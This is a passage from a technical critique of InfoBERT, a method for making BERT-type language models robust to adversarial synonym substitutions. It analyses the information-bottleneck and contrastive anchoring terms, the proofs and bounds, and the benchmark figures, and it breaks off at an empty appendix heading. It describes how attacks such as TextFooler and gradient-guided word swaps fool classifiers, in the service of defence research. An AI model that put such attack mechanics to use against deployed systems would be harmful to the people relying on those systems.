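Theorem 3.1 in InfoBERT states that the localised objective is never larger than the exact one, I(Y;T) − βI(X;T). Raising the localised objective therefore raises a floor under the exact one. A short proof is enough. The embedding layer is deterministic and handles each token separately, so the text fixes T completely and H(T|X) = 0. The entropy of a list is at most the sum of the entropies of its items. Each token also fixes its own vector, so H(Tᵢ|Xᵢ) = 0 as well. Together,

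I(X;T) = H(T) ≤ Σ H(Tᵢ) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ).

This bound is stronger than the theorem because it omits the factor n. If the tokens were independent, the plain sum would equal I(X;T), and the factor n would make the penalty on a 128-token text 128 times too large. In real text, words partly predict each other, so even the plain sum counts some information more than once. The factor does little harm in practice because Wang and colleagues leave it out of their final training loss.

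Their printed proof is longer and relies on the inequality I(X;Tᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Tᵢ), which is false in general. Suppose each phrase consists of an optional "not" followed by "good" or "bad", with all four combinations equally common, and let T indicate whether the phrase is favourable. T is the exclusive-or of the two choices, so neither the presence of "not" nor the adjective alone reveals anything about T, but together they determine it. The left side is therefore 1 bit and the right side is 0.

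The theorem still holds because a word embedding depends only on its own token, so I(X;Tᵢ) equals I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ), which is one of the terms on the right-hand side. But the example shows why the localised penalty can't simply be applied to a later layer. After the first transformer layer, a vector can encode combinations such as "not good", and a sum over single tokens could miss that information entirely.

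### A constant that training cannot lower

The determinism that makes the proof easy also undermines the penalty. If every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the vector reveals the token, so H(Xᵢ|Tᵢ) = 0 and

I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) = H(Xᵢ).

H(Xᵢ) depends on how often each token occurs, not on the vectors. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, it is at most 14.9 bits. The mutual information is the same whether the vectors for "film" and "movie" are far apart or differ only in the sixth decimal place. It falls only if all 1,024 numbers match exactly, which gradient descent will almost never produce. The gradient of the penalty is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training with the localised objective, taken literally, is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

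This problem first attracted attention in a dispute about why deep networks generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that a network first fits its data and then compresses it, and that the fall in I(X;T) helps explain good performance on new data. They measured the information by sorting each neuron's output into bins. Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), reported that these claims do not hold in general. They also pointed out that binning amounts to adding noise that the networks do not have in training or in use.

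Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, I(X;T) is infinite when the input is continuous and equals H(X) for almost all weights when the input is discrete. The rises and falls in the earlier plots must therefore have been estimation errors. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on 4,096 equally likely inputs, and as they made the bins smaller, the curves settled at ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, throughout training. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an analysis of networks with rounded activations, credits Amjad and Geiger with proving that I(X;T) is infinite for continuous inputs with all the standard activation functions. Text is discrete, so language models fall under the case where I(X;T) stays constant at H(X).

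Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, does not make the quantity useful as a penalty. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that networks are typically deterministic at test time even if they use dropout in training. During training, the numbers that remain in a 1,024-number embedding are still more than enough to identify the token.

Researchers continue to plot such curves for language models. In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) tracked estimates of I(X;T) in models such as RoBERTa and described a fitting phase followed by compression. They used a neural estimator and divided its output by the effective dimension of the representation, roughly the number of directions in which it varies. Their training objective also shifts weight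 over time from information about the input to information about the label. The estimator, the normalisation or the changing objective could each make the curve fall while the true mutual information stays at H(X).

### Noise makes distance matter

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) lists three proposed remedies: making the network random, quantising it, or both. Quantising word embeddings, which means rounding their values to a coarse grid, would let near-synonyms share a vector, so the mutual information could then fall. Wang and colleagues instead assume Gaussian noise around each embedding.

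If the later layers received tᵢ plus random noise instead of tᵢ, they would confuse words whose vectors lie close together, and I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) would depend on the distances between vectors. Goldfeld and colleagues compare this to sending symbols over a noisy channel. The mutual information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that a receiver can still tell apart.

The simplest case is a single coordinate in which the signal is normally distributed with variance S and the noise has variance N. The standard formula for this Gaussian channel is

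I = ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

With S = 1 and N = 0.1, the information is ½ log₂ 11, or about 1.73 bits. Multiplying every signal value by about 0.32 lowers S to 0.1 and the information to ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. Without the noise, the same rescaling would remove no information, since dividing by the same factor recovers every value exactly.

If the noise is independent across tokens, I(X;T) is still at most Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ), so the factor n is unnecessary.

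Goldfeld and colleagues insist that the network actually run with the noise, so that the information measured is the information available to later layers. They added noise to every hidden layer during both training and use. On a validation set of handwritten digits, a noise-free network made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. An encoder with moderate noise is therefore practical, at least on an easy image task.

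### The CLUB upper bound

Even with noise, I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) has no convenient formula for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. Minimising it calls for an upper bound, because pushing down a lower bound may leave the true value where it was. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed the one that InfoBERT uses, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. It compares how likely a representation is given its own input with how likely it is given an unrelated input:

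I_CLUB(X;T) = E over matched pairs of log p(t|x) − E over mismatched pairs of log p(t|x).

A matched pair consists of an input x and the representation t produced from it, while in a mismatched pair x and t are drawn independently. If T reveals a lot about X, a representation is far more likely given its own input than given another.

To see that this is an upper bound, write the mutual information as

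I(X;T) = E over matched pairs of log p(t|x) − E[ log p(t) ]

and subtract it from the bound. What remains is the average over t of

log p(t) − E over x of log p(t|x).

Since p(t) is the average of p(t|x) over all inputs, this compares the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so the first is never smaller (Jensen's inequality), and the gap cannot be negative. The bound is exact only if X and T are independent, in which case there is no information left to remove.

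In a batch of N examples, the estimator averages log p(t|x) over the N matched pairs and subtracts the average over all N² combinations. A variant reduces computation by drawing one random mismatch per example instead. Cheng and colleagues designed CLUB to improve on two earlier upper bounds. The first, used by the variational bottleneck and therefore by the sentence-level method, replaces p(t) with a fixed normal distribution, which can be far from the true p(t). The second estimates p(t) from the other examples in the batch and was numerically unstable in their experiments.

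The guarantee holds only if p(t|x) is the real distribution of the representation. Cheng and colleagues also allow a second neural network to approximate p(t|x), but the result is then certain to be an upper bound only if the approximation is closer to the true joint distribution of X and T than to a distribution in which the two are independent.

Cheng and colleagues met the stricter requirement in their own bottleneck experiment, where the encoder computed a mean and a variance from each image of a handwritten digit and sampled T from the resulting Gaussian. The classifier's error rate was 1.12% with CLUB, 1.13% with the fixed-normal bound, and 1.06% with the best variant. These differences are tiny, and none of the figures measures robustness.

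### The penalty becomes a distance

Wang and colleagues take p(t|xᵢ) to be a Gaussian centred on the embedding tᵢ with a constant variance σ². Its log-density is

log p(t|xᵢ) = constant − ‖t − tᵢ‖² / (2σ²).

When this goes into CLUB, the constants cancel. Writing c for 1/(2σ²), the penalty for the token at position k is

−c ‖t′ₖ − tₖ‖² + c · (average over j of ‖tⱼ − tₖ‖²),

where t′ₖ is a sample from the Gaussian around tₖ and the tⱼ are other embeddings. Training adds β times the sum of these penalties to the classification loss. This is equation 11 in InfoBERT. As printed, it divides a sum over N items by n, which leaves unclear whether the other embeddings come from the same text or from the whole batch.

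The matched-pair term, which contains t′ₖ, has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the sample moves away from its centre. But if the sample is tₖ plus noise of a fixed size, the difference t′ₖ − tₖ is the noise, which does not depend on the embeddings, so the term gives them no gradient. The mismatched-pair term grows with the distance between embeddings, so minimising it moves them closer together.

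Wang and colleagues say t′ₖ could be the embedding with noise added, an adversarial version of it, or tₖ itself ("assume σ = 0"). The last choice makes the matched-pair term zero and leaves only a penalty on the average squared distance between word embeddings. It also contradicts the derivation, because it treats σ as positive when setting the strength of the penalty and as zero when drawing a sample. If σ were zero throughout, c would be infinite and the mutual information would return to the constant H(Xᵢ). The adversarial choice can be worse. If t′ₖ were the embedding of a substituted word, the matched-pair term would reward pushing a word and its adversarial replacement apart, when a defence needs to bring them together.

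Sampling real noise would change little, because CLUB for a Gaussian of fixed variance, averaged over the noise, is still the mean squared distance between embeddings divided by 2σ². For the single coordinate in the channel example, the bound is S/N nats. When S = 1, it is 10 nats (14.4 bits), while the true value is 1.73 bits. When S = 0.1, it is 1.44 bits, while the true value is 0.5 bits.

The looseness of the CLUB bound matters because, as embeddings move closer together, the bound falls fastest where the information barely changes. Suppose that two equally common words have embeddings 20σ apart. Noise almost never confuses them, so the representation carries 1 bit about which word occurred. Halving the distance to 10σ still leaves 1 bit, to several decimal places, but lowers CLUB from 144 bits to 36. If the two embeddings are only σ apart, merging them removes at most 0.16 bits of information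 and lowers CLUB by 0.36 bits.

The true information in a noisy channel responds most to pairs of embeddings that are close enough for the noise to confuse, which are likely to include the near-synonyms an attacker would swap. A penalty based on squared distance instead responds most to pairs that are far apart, such as unrelated words. It pulls each embedding towards the average embedding with a force proportional to the distance between them, much as weight decay, an ordinary regulariser, pulls every parameter towards zero.

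The penalty doesn't depend on the label or the context, so it pulls "good" and "bad" together in the same way as "film" and "movie". Only the classification loss preserves useful distinctions. If the training labels give no reason to separate two words, their embeddings move closer together. As under the exact objective, "contrived" and "engineered" stay apart if the choice between them helps to predict the rating.

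### Can later layers undo the shrinkage?

Suppose that training moves every embedding towards the average until all distances are 3.2 times smaller, which makes the distance penalty ten times smaller. Later layers can restore the original distances by using larger weights, and BERT has the components needed for this, including learned constants and normalisation steps that reset the scale of each vector. The restored network makes the same predictions as before and is vulnerable to the same word swaps, despite its lower penalty.

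Real noise in the embeddings would prevent this workaround. A layer that multiplied the embeddings by 3.2 would also multiply the noise by 3.2, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio S/N unchanged, and no later layer could recover the information lost to noise. In InfoBERT, however, the noise is only an assumption used to derive the loss, and the classifier receives exact vectors at test time.

The later layers may not fully undo the shrinkage. Wang and colleagues fine-tune for only three passes over the inference data, with a small learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, starting from layers that pretraining has fitted to the original embeddings. The classification loss also pushes those layers to amplify only the distinctions that predict the label. In the best case, "good" and "bad" recover their distance in later layers while "film" and "movie" remain close, so that swapping "film" for "movie" moves the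 sentence representation less than it did before the shrinkage. This is a plausible mechanism for robustness, but it depends on distances and how much the network amplifies them, not on the number of bits in a deterministic embedding. A direct test would measure whether synonyms end up closer together relative to other words, both in the embeddings and in later layers, but Wang and colleagues report no such measurement.

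Shrinkage also affects the limit ε in their definition of an attack. If all the embeddings move closer together, more words fall within the same ε, so a fixed ε no longer describes the same attacker before and after training. An attacker who chooses from a list of synonyms, as TextFooler does, gains nothing from this.

### Which version worked best

Wang and colleagues tried modelling p(t|x) as the fixed Gaussian around each embedding and as a Gaussian whose mean and variance an auxiliary network learns to predict from the input. They also compared a penalty on word embeddings with one on the sentence representation. In all of these tests they set β to 0.05 and switched off adversarial training and InfoBERT's other regulariser, which ties the sentence representation to selected words.

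The models were trained on SNLI and MNLI, a broader collection of the same kind of sentence pairs. Some of the RoBERTa models were also trained on ANLI's adversarial examples and another inference dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training data | Penalty | ANLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | None | 26.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| BERT, ordinary data | Words, auxiliary network | 27.1 | 83.1 | 90.7 |
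| BERT, ordinary data | Words, fixed Gaussian | 27.7 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | None | 33.2 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | Sentence representation | 33.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | Words | 33.9 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, with adversarial data | None | 53.7 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, with adversarial data | Sentence representation | 55.1 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| RoBERTa, with adversarial data | Words | 56.2 | 90.5 | 93.3 |

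The fixed Gaussian raised BERT's ANLI accuracy by 1.2 points, twice the gain from the auxiliary network, and lowered clean accuracy on MNLI far less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second network made training harder. A more specific explanation is that the embedding is an exact function of the token, so a good enough auxiliary network can predict it perfectly. As the network's predictions improve, the best-fitting variance approaches zero and the log-likelihood grows without limit, which makes the penalty increasingly unstable.

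All the gains on ordinary training data are small. ANLI has 3,200 test questions, so a gain of 1.2 points is about 38 answers, and the 0.1-point advantage of penalising words over penalising the sentence representation is about three. Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points from sampling, and the published comparison gives one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. BERT's scores are also below the 33% expected from guessing, so a model could improve on them by moving closer to random guessing. The last three rows are more persuasive, because the penalty on words gained 2.5 points, or about 80 answers, from a starting score well above chance.

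These comparisons all use a fixed adversarial set written by people. None includes a word-substitution attack, although the theory behind the penalty describes synonym swaps.

### How strong the penalty should be

For the full method, Wang and colleagues chose β by grid search. On inference tasks they used 0.05 for RoBERTa and 0.001 for BERT. When the bottleneck penalty was BERT's only regulariser, the best value was 0.05. For question answering with RoBERTa they used 0.00005, a thousand times less than for inference with the same model. In the exact objective, β is the penalty per bit of information. These values can't be read that way, because the penalty they multiply is a sum of squared distances times a constant c that depends on the assumed noise, so β also has to account for the scale of the embeddings and the choice of σ.

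Wang and colleagues attribute the low value for question answering to the form of the answers. The model has to mark the exact words in the passage that answer the question, so it relies more on word-level detail. Their explanation is consistent with a penalty that pulls all words together, since blurring the differences between words should hurt performance more when the output is a span of words.

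They also plotted F1 scores on question answering for a range of β. Strengthening the penalty from a very small β raised the scores on both ordinary and adversarial questions. Both scores peaked at β = 0.00005, and the ordinary score began to fall at larger values. Tuning β on ordinary questions alone would therefore have led to the same setting. The shared peak also suggests that part of the benefit is ordinary regularisation, since a penalty that worked only by removing fragile information would not obviously improve answers to unmodified questions.

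## Tying the sentence to stable words

InfoBERT's other regulariser raises mutual information instead of lowering it. It selects the words in each text that Wang and colleagues consider both useful and stable, and trains the sentence representation to carry information about them. Wang and colleagues call the embeddings of these words anchored features, although in their conference abstract they make the stronger claim that these are "local robust features".

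Rewarding information was already common in image research. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, trained image encoders without labels by maximising the mutual information between the input and the encoder's output. Wang and colleagues cite a warning by Tian and colleagues that this may also bring in noisy information that an attacker can use. They therefore choose the words first and raise the information only for those. The full objective is

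maximise I(Y;T) − nβ Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) + α Σ I(T_k;Z).

The last sum runs over the selected words, and Z is the sentence representation from BERT's final layer. The weight α is 0.005 for both natural language inference and question answering.

### Selecting the words

The selection takes one gradient computation per text:

1. Add a perturbation δ to the word embeddings, with every entry set to zero, and compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to it. This gives one gradient vector gᵢ for each word.
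2. Compute the length ‖gᵢ‖₂ of each vector and rank the words from smallest to largest.
3. Keep the words whose rank, divided by the number of words, lies between a lower threshold and an upper one.

Wang and colleagues rank words by the size of their gradients, which requires the gradient calculation that starts a PGD attack but not the perturbation step. They treat words with small gradients, such as stop words and punctuation, as carrying too little information, and words with the largest gradients as fragile. In the main text, they suggest keeping words ranked between 50% and 80%, but their experiments used 50% to 90% for natural language inference and 75% to 95% for question answering.

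Take the positive review "The film is slow but the final scene is superb", with invented gradient norms:

| Rank | Word | Gradient norm | Thresholds 0.5–0.9 | Thresholds 0.75–0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.02 | | |
| 2 | the | 0.03 | | |
| 3 | is | 0.04 | | |
| 4 | is | 0.05 | | |
| 5 | final | 0.11 | kept | |
| 6 | film | 0.14 | kept | |
| 7 | scene | 0.18 | kept | |
| 8 | but | 0.32 | kept | kept |
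| 9 | slow | 0.47 | kept | kept |
| 10 | superb | 0.83 | | |

Both settings discard "superb", the word that makes the review positive, and keep "slow", which suggests a negative one. Real gradients might rank the words differently, but the rule does not prevent this outcome.

### What a gradient norm measures

The norm measures how fast the loss changes when a word's vector moves a tiny distance in the worst direction. A word substitution moves the vector a particular distance in a particular direction. To a first approximation, replacing the embedding tᵢ with t′ᵢ changes the loss by

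gᵢ · (t′ᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ ‖gᵢ‖ ‖t′ᵢ − tᵢ‖.

A word's exposure to attack therefore depends on its available synonyms as well as on its gradient. If the closest acceptable synonym for "superb" is 0.3 away, swapping it raises the loss by at most about 0.25. If the synonym for "slow" is 1.0 away, the swap could raise the loss by up to 0.47, so "slow", which the rule keeps, may be more exposed. A name or a number may have no acceptable synonym, yet the rule would still label it fragile if its gradient were large. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the swap moves the vector further.

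The norm is no better as a measure of usefulness. In a two-class task, let s be the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", and let p be the probability it gives to "positive". The gradient at word i is −(1 − p) ∂s/∂tᵢ if the correct label is positive and p ∂s/∂tᵢ if it is negative. Either way, every word's gradient has the same factor in front, so the ranking is identical for both labels. The rule can't distinguish a word that supports the correct answer from one that supports the wrong answer. (With three classes, as in most inference tasks, the label can affect the ranking, though the norm still ignores which way a word pushes the prediction.)

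The thresholds are also quotas, so about a tenth of the words in every inference text count as fragile and about half as uninformative, even if none of its words are actually fragile. Because the gradients come from the current model, a word can move between groups during training.

Dropping the top-ranked words can still be justified. The words that TextFooler attacks first often have large gradients, and a model that spreads its evidence over more of the text should be harder to fool by changing one or two words. The classification loss also still allows the model to use "superb", and with α at 0.005 the anchoring term may have only a weak effect. But when a single word decides a text's label, there is no other evidence to anchor to.

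Wang and colleagues give two examples of words their method selects. In the first, the premise describes two women sitting near a pile of poker chips and playing cards, and the hypothesis is "Two woman playing poker". They identify "Two", "playing", "card" and "poker" as anchored words. In the second, a premise about people upside down on a roller coaster is paired with a hypothesis about a ride at an amusement park, and the selected words include "People", "flipped upside" and "roller". These choices look sensible, and they show that the rule does not always discard the decisive words.

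However, the rule keeps about seven of the seventeen words in the poker example. Most of the words it rejects at the bottom are likely to be function words, so even a random choice among the rest would look reasonable. The examples also do not show that the selected words withstand substitution. Elsewhere in the paper, TextFooler changes an undefended BERT's answer by altering "Two dogs play" to "Two dogs gaming", although "playing" is described as stable in the poker example. Whether a word is stable depends on its sentence and on the model.

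### The contrastive term

InfoBERT estimates I(T_k;Z) with InfoNCE, a method that turns measuring information into a guessing game. For two variables X and Y, draw K matched pairs. Then take one x and ask which of the K values of y came with it. A neural network called the critic gives each pairing a score f, and the estimate is the average of

log [ exp f(x₁,y₁) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(x₁,yⱼ) ) ].

The correct partner y₁ is the positive, and the others are negatives. If the scores are equal, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is 0. If the positive's score is far above the negatives' scores, the fraction approaches K. It can't exceed K because the positive's score is also in the denominator, so the estimate can't exceed log K. With K = 6 the ceiling is 1.79 nats, or 2.58 bits, and measuring 10 bits takes at least 1,024 samples. Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation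 With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, describe this ceiling as the trade-off for a stable estimate. Several other estimators have no such ceiling, but their variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

In InfoBERT, a positive is a selected word paired with the sentence representation of its text, and the negatives are discarded words. The critic is a small neural network with 300 hidden units. The formula as printed sums over only the negatives, so the objective has no upper bound. The critic can keep increasing it by raising the positive's score and lowering the negatives' scores.

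The choice of negatives causes a more serious problem. InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information when the negatives follow the same overall distribution as the positives and are independent of the sentence, which is how Guo and colleagues define it. The discarded words used as negatives have a different distribution by design, since "the" and "is" will be discarded far more often than "scene".

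The estimate can be high even when the sentence representation Z carries no information. In the review above, the inference thresholds give five negatives: "The", "the", "is", "is" and "superb". Suppose the critic's scores don't depend on Z, and are 0 for "the" and "is" and 10 for every other word. For each kept word, the fraction is then almost exactly 3, because the positive and "superb" share nearly all of the total. The estimate is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Because the scores don't depend on Z, the estimate would be the same if Z were constant, and the term would give Z no gradient.

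With many negatives that are independent of Z, the best critic would push the estimate towards

I(T_k;Z) + D_KL(kept words ‖ discarded words),

where the second term measures how much the two groups' distributions differ. Training does not have to end up with a critic that relies only on this difference. Many words appear in the kept group in one text and in the discarded group in another, and the critic can separate those cases only by using the sentence. But a high estimate does not by itself indicate a sentence representation that carries more information about the kept words.

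### Information or geometry?

Even with correct negatives, such objectives may work for reasons other than the information they estimate. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested this by cutting images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves. They trained one encoder for each half to raise the estimated mutual information between the two outputs. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the encoded top half. The classifier reached about 85% accuracy when given raw pixels instead.

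Tschannen and colleagues trained invertible encoders, which lose no information, so the true mutual information was the same for every setting of the weights. Training still raised the InfoNCE estimate, and digit recognition improved with it. They then trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well below the accuracy on raw pixels. The mutual information was the same in both cases, so it could not explain the difference in accuracy.

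Their other experiments varied the critic and the encoder. More flexible critics can give tighter bounds, but representations trained with the most flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, while those trained with simpler critics did clearly better. When convolutional and fully connected encoders reached the same estimated information, the convolutional ones gave much better digit recognition, although both reached about 94% under ordinary supervised training. In the version published in 2020, they conclude that the success of these methods "cannot be attributed to the properties of MI alone".

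The experiment with invertible encoders applies almost directly to InfoBERT. Just as a word embedding identifies its token, the sentence representation Z of a deterministic BERT will almost certainly identify the whole text, so I(T_k;Z) already equals its maximum, H(T_k). The anchoring term therefore cannot increase this mutual information. As with the bottleneck penalty, any benefit must come from how the training loss rearranges the vectors.

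Tschannen and colleagues suggest a way to understand that rearrangement. They rewrite InfoNCE as

log K − average of log [ 1 + Σ exp( f(negative) − f(positive) ) ],

which, with a simple enough critic, matches a loss used in metric learning. There the goal is to place an item closer to its positive examples than to its negative ones. In InfoBERT, this means matching the sentence representation to the kept words and away from the discarded ones. Metric learning doesn't require negatives from any particular distribution, so InfoBERT's choice of discarded words is legitimate on this reading. It is just no longer an estimate of mutual information.

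This reading plausibly explains robustness, because a sentence representation that relies less on fragile words may change less when an attacker replaces them. But the term does not compare the representation before and after a replacement. It makes the critic score some words higher than others, and the classifier may still depend on the low-scoring words.

Wang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the sentence representation and the words on adversarial test data. They did this for a model trained on ordinary data and again after retraining with adversarial examples added. The estimates rose after retraining, more for kept words than for discarded ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the kept words have a stronger impact on robustness.

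The comparison shows at most an association, because the extra training data changed the whole model. It also groups fragile words with uninformative ones. At the inference thresholds, the rule discards roughly five words with small gradients for every word with a large gradient. The smaller average rise among discarded words could therefore come entirely from words such as "the", while fragile words gained as much as the kept ones. Separate averages for the two kinds of discarded word would show whether this happened.

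### Does anchoring undo the compression?

One part of the objective penalises information about every word, and another rewards information about some of the same words. Their exact forms are closely linked. For a word at a fixed position,

I(Tᵢ;Z) ≤ H(Tᵢ) = I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ),

so the penalised quantity is an upper limit on the rewarded one. If training merged the embeddings of "film" and "movie", no later layer could recover which word the text contained, and the sentence representation could not carry that detail either.

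The two goals can coexist if the sentence representation retains the stable words and discards the others. A bottleneck penalty on only the discarded words would serve this aim directly, but InfoBERT's applies equally to every word. In practice the two terms conflict somewhat, because the bottleneck draws all word vectors together while the contrastive term requires enough distance between kept and discarded words for the critic to distinguish them. The conflict would be sharper if the penalty applied to the sentence representation itself. I(T_k;Z) can be no larger than I(X;Z), so anchoring would reward some of the information that the penalty is meant to remove.

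The tuned settings are weak evidence that the bottleneck competes with the rest of the method. For BERT on inference tasks, the best β was fifty times smaller in the full method than with the bottleneck alone. But for RoBERTa it was the same in both cases, so the difference for BERT may be due to noise in the search as much as to a real conflict.

Robustness can also improve when training raises mutual information without any compression. In *QAInfomax*, Yeh and Chen (2019) added a regulariser that maximises mutual information among the passage, the question and the answer, to try to stop the model learning superficial correlations. They reported the best results at the time on Adversarial SQuAD. Retaining more information is a natural remedy for that dataset's distracting sentences, but it may not help against synonym swaps.

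### The two regularisers apart

Wang and colleagues also tested each regulariser alone on ANLI. They trained BERT on ordinary inference data, with and without FreeLB's adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Regulariser | ANLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 26.5 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary | Bottleneck only | 27.7 | 85.9 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary | Anchoring only | 28.0 | 86.6 | 91.9 |
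| Ordinary | Both | 29.2 | 85.9 | 91.6 |
| FreeLB | None | 27.7 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB | Bottleneck only | 29.3 | 87.0 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB | Anchoring only | 30.3 | 86.9 | 92.3 |
| FreeLB | Both | 30.9 | 87.2 | 92.2 |

With ordinary training, anchoring gained 1.5 points and the bottleneck 1.2. The difference is about ten questions, too few to rank them. Each alone roughly matched FreeLB, and Wang and colleagues report that InfoBERT takes a third to a half less training time. Anchoring barely lowered the score on ordinary MNLI text, where the bottleneck lost 0.8 points.

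The gain from both regularisers together, 2.7 points, is exactly the sum of their separate gains. Under FreeLB, however, the separate gains are 1.6 and 2.6 points and the combined gain is 3.2, not 4.2, so the first result is weak evidence that the regularisers have different effects. The combined model may also have used the much weaker β reported for the full method, in which case the rows differ in more than which terms are switched on. Even with these gains, every ANLI score in the table is below chance.

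The figures appear to mix development and test scores. In the main ANLI results, 29.2 and 30.9 are the full method's scores on the development set, which Wang and colleagues used to select their best models. The baseline of 26.5 is a test score. FreeLB's 27.7 matches neither its development score of 28.3 nor its test score of 27.4. On the test set, adding both regularisers raised BERT's accuracy from 26.5% to 28.7% with ordinary training, a gain of 2.2 points. With FreeLB, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 28.2%, a gain of 0.8 points rather than the apparent 3.2. There are no test scores for the bottleneck or anchoring on its own.

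Even if anchoring reliably helped, the comparison would not show whether the selection rule contributed, because it does not test anchoring the sentence to randomly chosen words or to the high-gradient words that the rule discards. If random words worked equally well, the benefit would come from tying the sentence representation to its word embeddings in general, and the distinction between stable and fragile words would be unnecessary.

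## The bound from information to robustness

Wang and colleagues support the bottleneck penalty with both experiments and a proof. Their Theorem 3.2 relates the information in the word embeddings to the damage an attack does, and they conclude that reducing this information narrows the performance gap between ordinary and adversarial text. The proof contains errors, and even a corrected version gives no useful bound for realistic text. Other researchers obtain more relevant guarantees by penalising quantities other than mutual information, but their assumptions do not hold for text.

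### What the theorem states

Let X be an ordinary text of n words and T its word embeddings, and let X′ and T′ be the attacked text and its embeddings. Let m be the number of different values T can take, which is finite because the vocabulary is finite. The theorem is

|I(Y;T) − I(Y;T′)| ≤ B₀
 + B₁ m^{1/2} Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)^{1/2} + B₂ m^{3/4} Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)^{1/4}
 + B₃ m^{1/2} Σ I(X′ᵢ;T′ᵢ)^{1/2} + B₄ m^{3/4} Σ I(X′ᵢ;T′ᵢ)^{1/4}.

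Wang and colleagues treat I(Y;T) as the model's performance on ordinary text and I(Y;T′) as its performance under attack, so the left side represents the drop in performance. On the right, the four terms other than B₀ depend on the information in the embeddings. The bottleneck penalty targets I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ), and Wang and colleagues expect that combining it with adversarial training will also lower I(X′ᵢ;T′ᵢ).

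### How the proof works

Mutual information is a difference of entropies, I(Y;T) = H(T) − H(T|Y). The drop therefore cannot exceed the sum of two entropy gaps:

|H(T|Y) − H(T′|Y)| + |H(T) − H(T′)|.

For the conditional gap, consider one label y and one representation t. The attack changes how often each text occurs with that label, from p(x|y) to q(x|y), so the probability of t changes by

Σₓ p(t|x) [ p(x|y) − q(x|y) ].

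The differences in brackets add up to zero, so if every text produced t with the same probability, the whole sum would also be zero and the attacker could not change how often t occurs. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to 2√V, where V is the sum of the squared deviations of p(t|x) from its average over all texts. Wang and colleagues then convert this limit on the change in probability into a limit on the change in entropy.

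Mutual information enters through Bayes' rule, p(t|x) = p(t) p(x|t) / p(x). It implies that V is small when knowing t barely changes the probabilities of the texts. Pinsker's inequality measures that change:

Σₓ |p(x|t) − p(x)| ≤ √( 2 ln 2 · D_KL[ p(x|t) ‖ p(x) ] ),

with the divergence in bits. Averaged over t, the divergence is I(X;T). Summing over the m values of T produces the powers of m, and the inequality behind Theorem 3.1 replaces I(X;T) with the information about single tokens. The division by p(x) in Bayes' rule leaves a large constant,

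B = 4√(2 ln 2) / p_min ≈ 4.71 / p_min,

where p_min is the probability of the rarest text. The theorem's coefficients are B₁ = n^{1/2} B ln(1/B) and B₂ = n^{1/4} B. B₃ and B₄ follow the same formulas but use the rarest attacked text.

Wang and colleagues argue by counting that the other gap, |H(T) − H(T′)|, is at most ln C if no text has more than C adversarial versions within the distance ε. If each of the n words in a text has at most k substitutes, C is at most kⁿ, so B₀ is at most n ln k.

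### Putting in numbers

Natural language inference has three labels, so I(Y;T) and I(Y;T′) both lie between 0 and ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The drop from one to the other therefore cannot exceed ln 3 for any model or attack. For a text of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, the constant B₀ can reach 20 ln 10, or about 46 nats. The theorem's bound is then 42 times the largest possible drop, even if the embeddings carry no information. B₀ can fall below ln 3 only if no text has more than two adversarial versions.

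The other terms are far larger. Suppose there are a million equally common texts, each with its own representation. Then p_min is one in a million, B is 4.7 million and m^{3/4} is about 31,600. If each of the 20 embeddings carries 5 bits about its token, the B₂ term is about 9 trillion. For that term to fall below 1.10, each embedding would have to carry less than about 10⁻⁵¹ bits. Unequal frequencies make B larger, because it depends on the rarest text. The attack also makes B larger, since 20 words with 10 substitutes each allow 10²⁰ versions of a single sentence. If they all occur, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰.

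Wang and colleagues found that InfoBERT was most robust to saved TextFooler examples when combined with adversarial training, and they present this as confirmation of the theorem. But the theorem's inequality is so loose that any experimental result would satisfy it, which means the accuracy figures can't test the theorem.

### Errors in the appendix

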